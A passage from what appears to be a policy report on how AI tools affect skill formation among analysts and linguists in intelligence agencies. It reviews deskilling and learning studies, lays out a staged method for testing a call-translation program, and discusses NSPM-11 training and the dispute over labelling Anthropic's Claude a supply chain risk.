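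They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex.

The study had no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and that the extra workload could explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, although these were rare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

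A more careful trial in Norway found no lasting effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
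|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better or worse without it than they had at the start, so they had neither learned from it nor lost skill. Their result is less certain because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

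The two studies suggest that experts could lose skills quickly, but this is far from established. The findings apply best to imagery analysts, who also scan pictures in which software has marked objects. They are much less relevant to translation, which depends more on knowing a language than on visual attention.

### Learning with an assistant

The evidence on people learning something new is stronger. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The assisted group didn't finish significantly faster.

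The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. That is a problem for any plan to have juniors go straight to supervising a machine, because their job would be to find its errors.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
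| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are very small. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

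Larger experiments suggest the same. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one, about half of the 585 participants used a chatbot to work through fraction problems, while the rest worked without one. Everyone then tried three more problems unaided. The chatbot users solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. An earlier version of the experiment found a wider gap, but its rules for excluding participants may have exaggerated it. Most of the difference came from the 61 per cent of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints.

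In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles. Two of the three groups also had a button that revealed part of the solution for a small fee. People with the cheapest help improved least, but the differences between the groups were statistically weak. Those who spent longer on a puzzle before pressing the button improved more, and how often they pressed it made no separate difference. Judging people by their performance with help overestimated how well they later did without it. A manager who judges a trainee by her AI-assisted translations will probably overestimate how well she translates alone.

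One remedy for that is an occasional test without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users improved more slowly if they practised in a way the study associates with AI, but this was not true of users who had reached elite contests. The study attributes the difference to contests that ban AI, which screen out people who let it practise for them but not those who practise alongside it.

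None of these participants were analysts or linguists, and most of the experiments lasted an hour or less, so the results can't show what happens over a career. Learning an unfamiliar software library for a task is fairly similar to a new analyst learning how a port authority keeps its records, while working on fractions and puzzles is less similar. The finding that seems most likely to carry over is that people learn when they still do the reasoning, whether or not a machine is available. This is also easier to test than the broader worry in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that AI is changing how analysts think.

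An agency could act on this with a moderate loss of output. Suppose a junior linguist works 35 hours a week, and a call takes her 60 minutes to translate by hand or 11 minutes with a machine draft and a check, as in the earlier example. She finishes 35 calls a week by hand, or about 190 with the machine. If she spends one day a week translating by hand, and looks at the machine's version only afterwards, she finishes about 160. This reduces her output by about a sixth, but the agency keeps a linguist who can tell when the machine is wrong.

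### Does the freed time go to deeper work?

The usual reply to the apprenticeship problem is that automation frees people for more demanding work, which will teach them more. NGA's former director of analysis made this case for imagery. Canter (2026), who served in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, makes a similar case for staff work in national security agencies in *Automating the Action Officer*. Canter is confident that automating much of this work would produce better decisions, but warns that too much automation would weaken the staff's critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability.

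Automation can save time, as it did in the opioid review, but analysts won't necessarily use that time for deeper work. Some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial spent the time they saved writing questions for the assistant, up to 11 minutes in a task that took about 23. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to let the agency triage far more material, which suggests that part of the time saved will go to handling the extra volume.

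The argument that automation frees analysts for deeper work is more convincing for senior analysts than for juniors. An analyst who has followed a navy for fifteen years can use a free afternoon to ask why it is buying missiles at all, but one in her second month doesn't yet know enough to find that question interesting. An agency could check whether the saved time goes to deeper work by recording how many hours analysts spend on questions that no routine report covers, before and after it introduces a tool.

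### Learning from low-risk use

Agencies can learn about a tool before anything important depends on it. Suppose an agency is considering a program that translates telephone calls from the port's dialect, and wants to use it to produce gists. The numbers in this example are invented.

The testers start with 300 archived recordings whose translations linguists have already confirmed, including 100 from noisy lines. Before they run the program, they agree to approve it for gists only if they can be reasonably sure that it makes a serious error in fewer than 10 per cent of calls. Setting this limit first stops anybody from adjusting it to fit the result. After the run, two linguists mark the errors by type.

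| Serious errors | Clear line (200 calls) | Noisy line (100 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or place | 3 | 9 |
| "Not" dropped or added | 1 | 7 |
| Wrong number or date | 2 | 4 |
| One meaning given for an ambiguous word | 4 | 3 |
| Passage left out | 2 | 5 |
| Calls with at least one serious error | 10 (5%) | 22 (22%) |

With samples of this size, the true rate is probably between 3 and 9 per cent on clear lines, where the program passes, and between 15 and 31 per cent on noisy ones, where it fails. The overall figure of 11 per cent would not have shown this difference.

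Next, the program translates new calls alongside the linguists for six weeks. The linguists work as usual without seeing its output, and nobody uses that output in a report. Another linguist compares both translations with the recording, without knowing which is which. Suppose the program makes a serious error in nine of 150 clear-line calls and the linguists in four. The program's rate of 6 per cent is close to the rate expected from the archive, and the agency now also knows its own linguists' error rate, which it may never have measured before. Junior linguists can do much of this translating, so the trial also gives them practice.

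The agency then lets the program write gists only of clear-line calls. Noisy calls still go to linguists, and a linguist still confirms every quotation. The agency uses the error table to train reviewers and can keep measuring their performance with planted errors and audits.

When the vendor releases a new version, the testers run the same 300 calls again. Suppose the new version makes serious errors in eight of the clear-line calls, down from ten. It has fixed eight of the old failures and introduced six new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. For the reviewers, the change is larger than the drop from ten to eight suggests, because six of the eight calls that now go wrong used to come out right.

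The drawback is the time this takes. If two linguists each spend half an hour on each of 300 calls, one round takes 300 hours of work. They can save time in later rounds by marking only the passages that changed. The testers also need some new calls each time, and they must keep the archive away from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the program to it.

### Training programmes

ICD 505 requires staff to understand the appropriate use of each AI system. That takes knowledge of the particular tool, which a general course doesn't provide.

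The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered a broader programme. It gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum must train relevant staff to use AI according to the rules and keep them informed of what the most advanced systems can and can't do. The memorandum doesn't require the two officials to publish the curriculum.

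A curriculum for the whole national security workforce will presumably be general, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a course that covers only the basics might make people trust a machine more. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison argues for AI literacy training specifically for analysts, who could practise on errors from their own agency's tools.

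NSPM-11 relies more on recruitment to find people who can test and buy systems. It directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers, and starts work on a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on. It also includes plans for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress funds it. Outside experts can design a good trial, but they still need the agency's linguists to mark the errors.

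SCSP suggested in 2024 that American and Australian agencies exchange their test results and try out AI together on a shared classified cloud. This would save each some work. But a result for one dialect and one kind of telephone line may not hold for another, so the partners would have to share the error tables as well as the totals.

### When the model has to go

An agency can quickly lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to how well the model translates. Anthropic's contracts for national security work barred the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of what followed. In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude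 a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The courts have since reached different conclusions about different legal powers. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). This ruling blocks the order for all federal agencies to cut ties with the company, but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law. The Pentagon may therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic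 a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The NSA, NGA and NRO are part of the Defense Department, but the CIA isn't. So after these rulings, two agencies working on the same port could face different rules about the same model.

The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic worried about what the department might do with the model. Whoever is right, the linguist can lose a tool she has spent a year getting to know, through either a vendor's restriction or a customer's order.

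NSPM-11 calls for agencies to buy from several vendors. It also directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Having several suppliers makes it easier to cope with losing one, but it gives staff more to learn. If an agency uses three models for five languages and each model changes twice a year, it faces 30 retests a year. At 300 hours each, they would occupy about five linguists full time. The memorandum also calls for agencies to adopt the newest models quickly, which shortens the useful life of what staff know about the old ones.

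Some of that knowledge still applies when the agency changes models. Errors caused by a noisy line or an ambiguous word will probably recur with the next program, while repeated misspellings of one family name may disappear. If the agency logs the likely cause of each mistake, it can carry over what it knows about noise and ambiguity and retest for errors that may have been specific to the old model. The agency should also own its test recordings, confirmed translations and logs, so that a vendor can't take them away when the contract ends.

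With those, 180 days is enough to put a replacement translation tool through the staged trial. It may not be enough if dozens of tools run on the same model and need the same few linguists. In the meantime, linguists who have kept translating by hand one day a week can translate the urgent calls.
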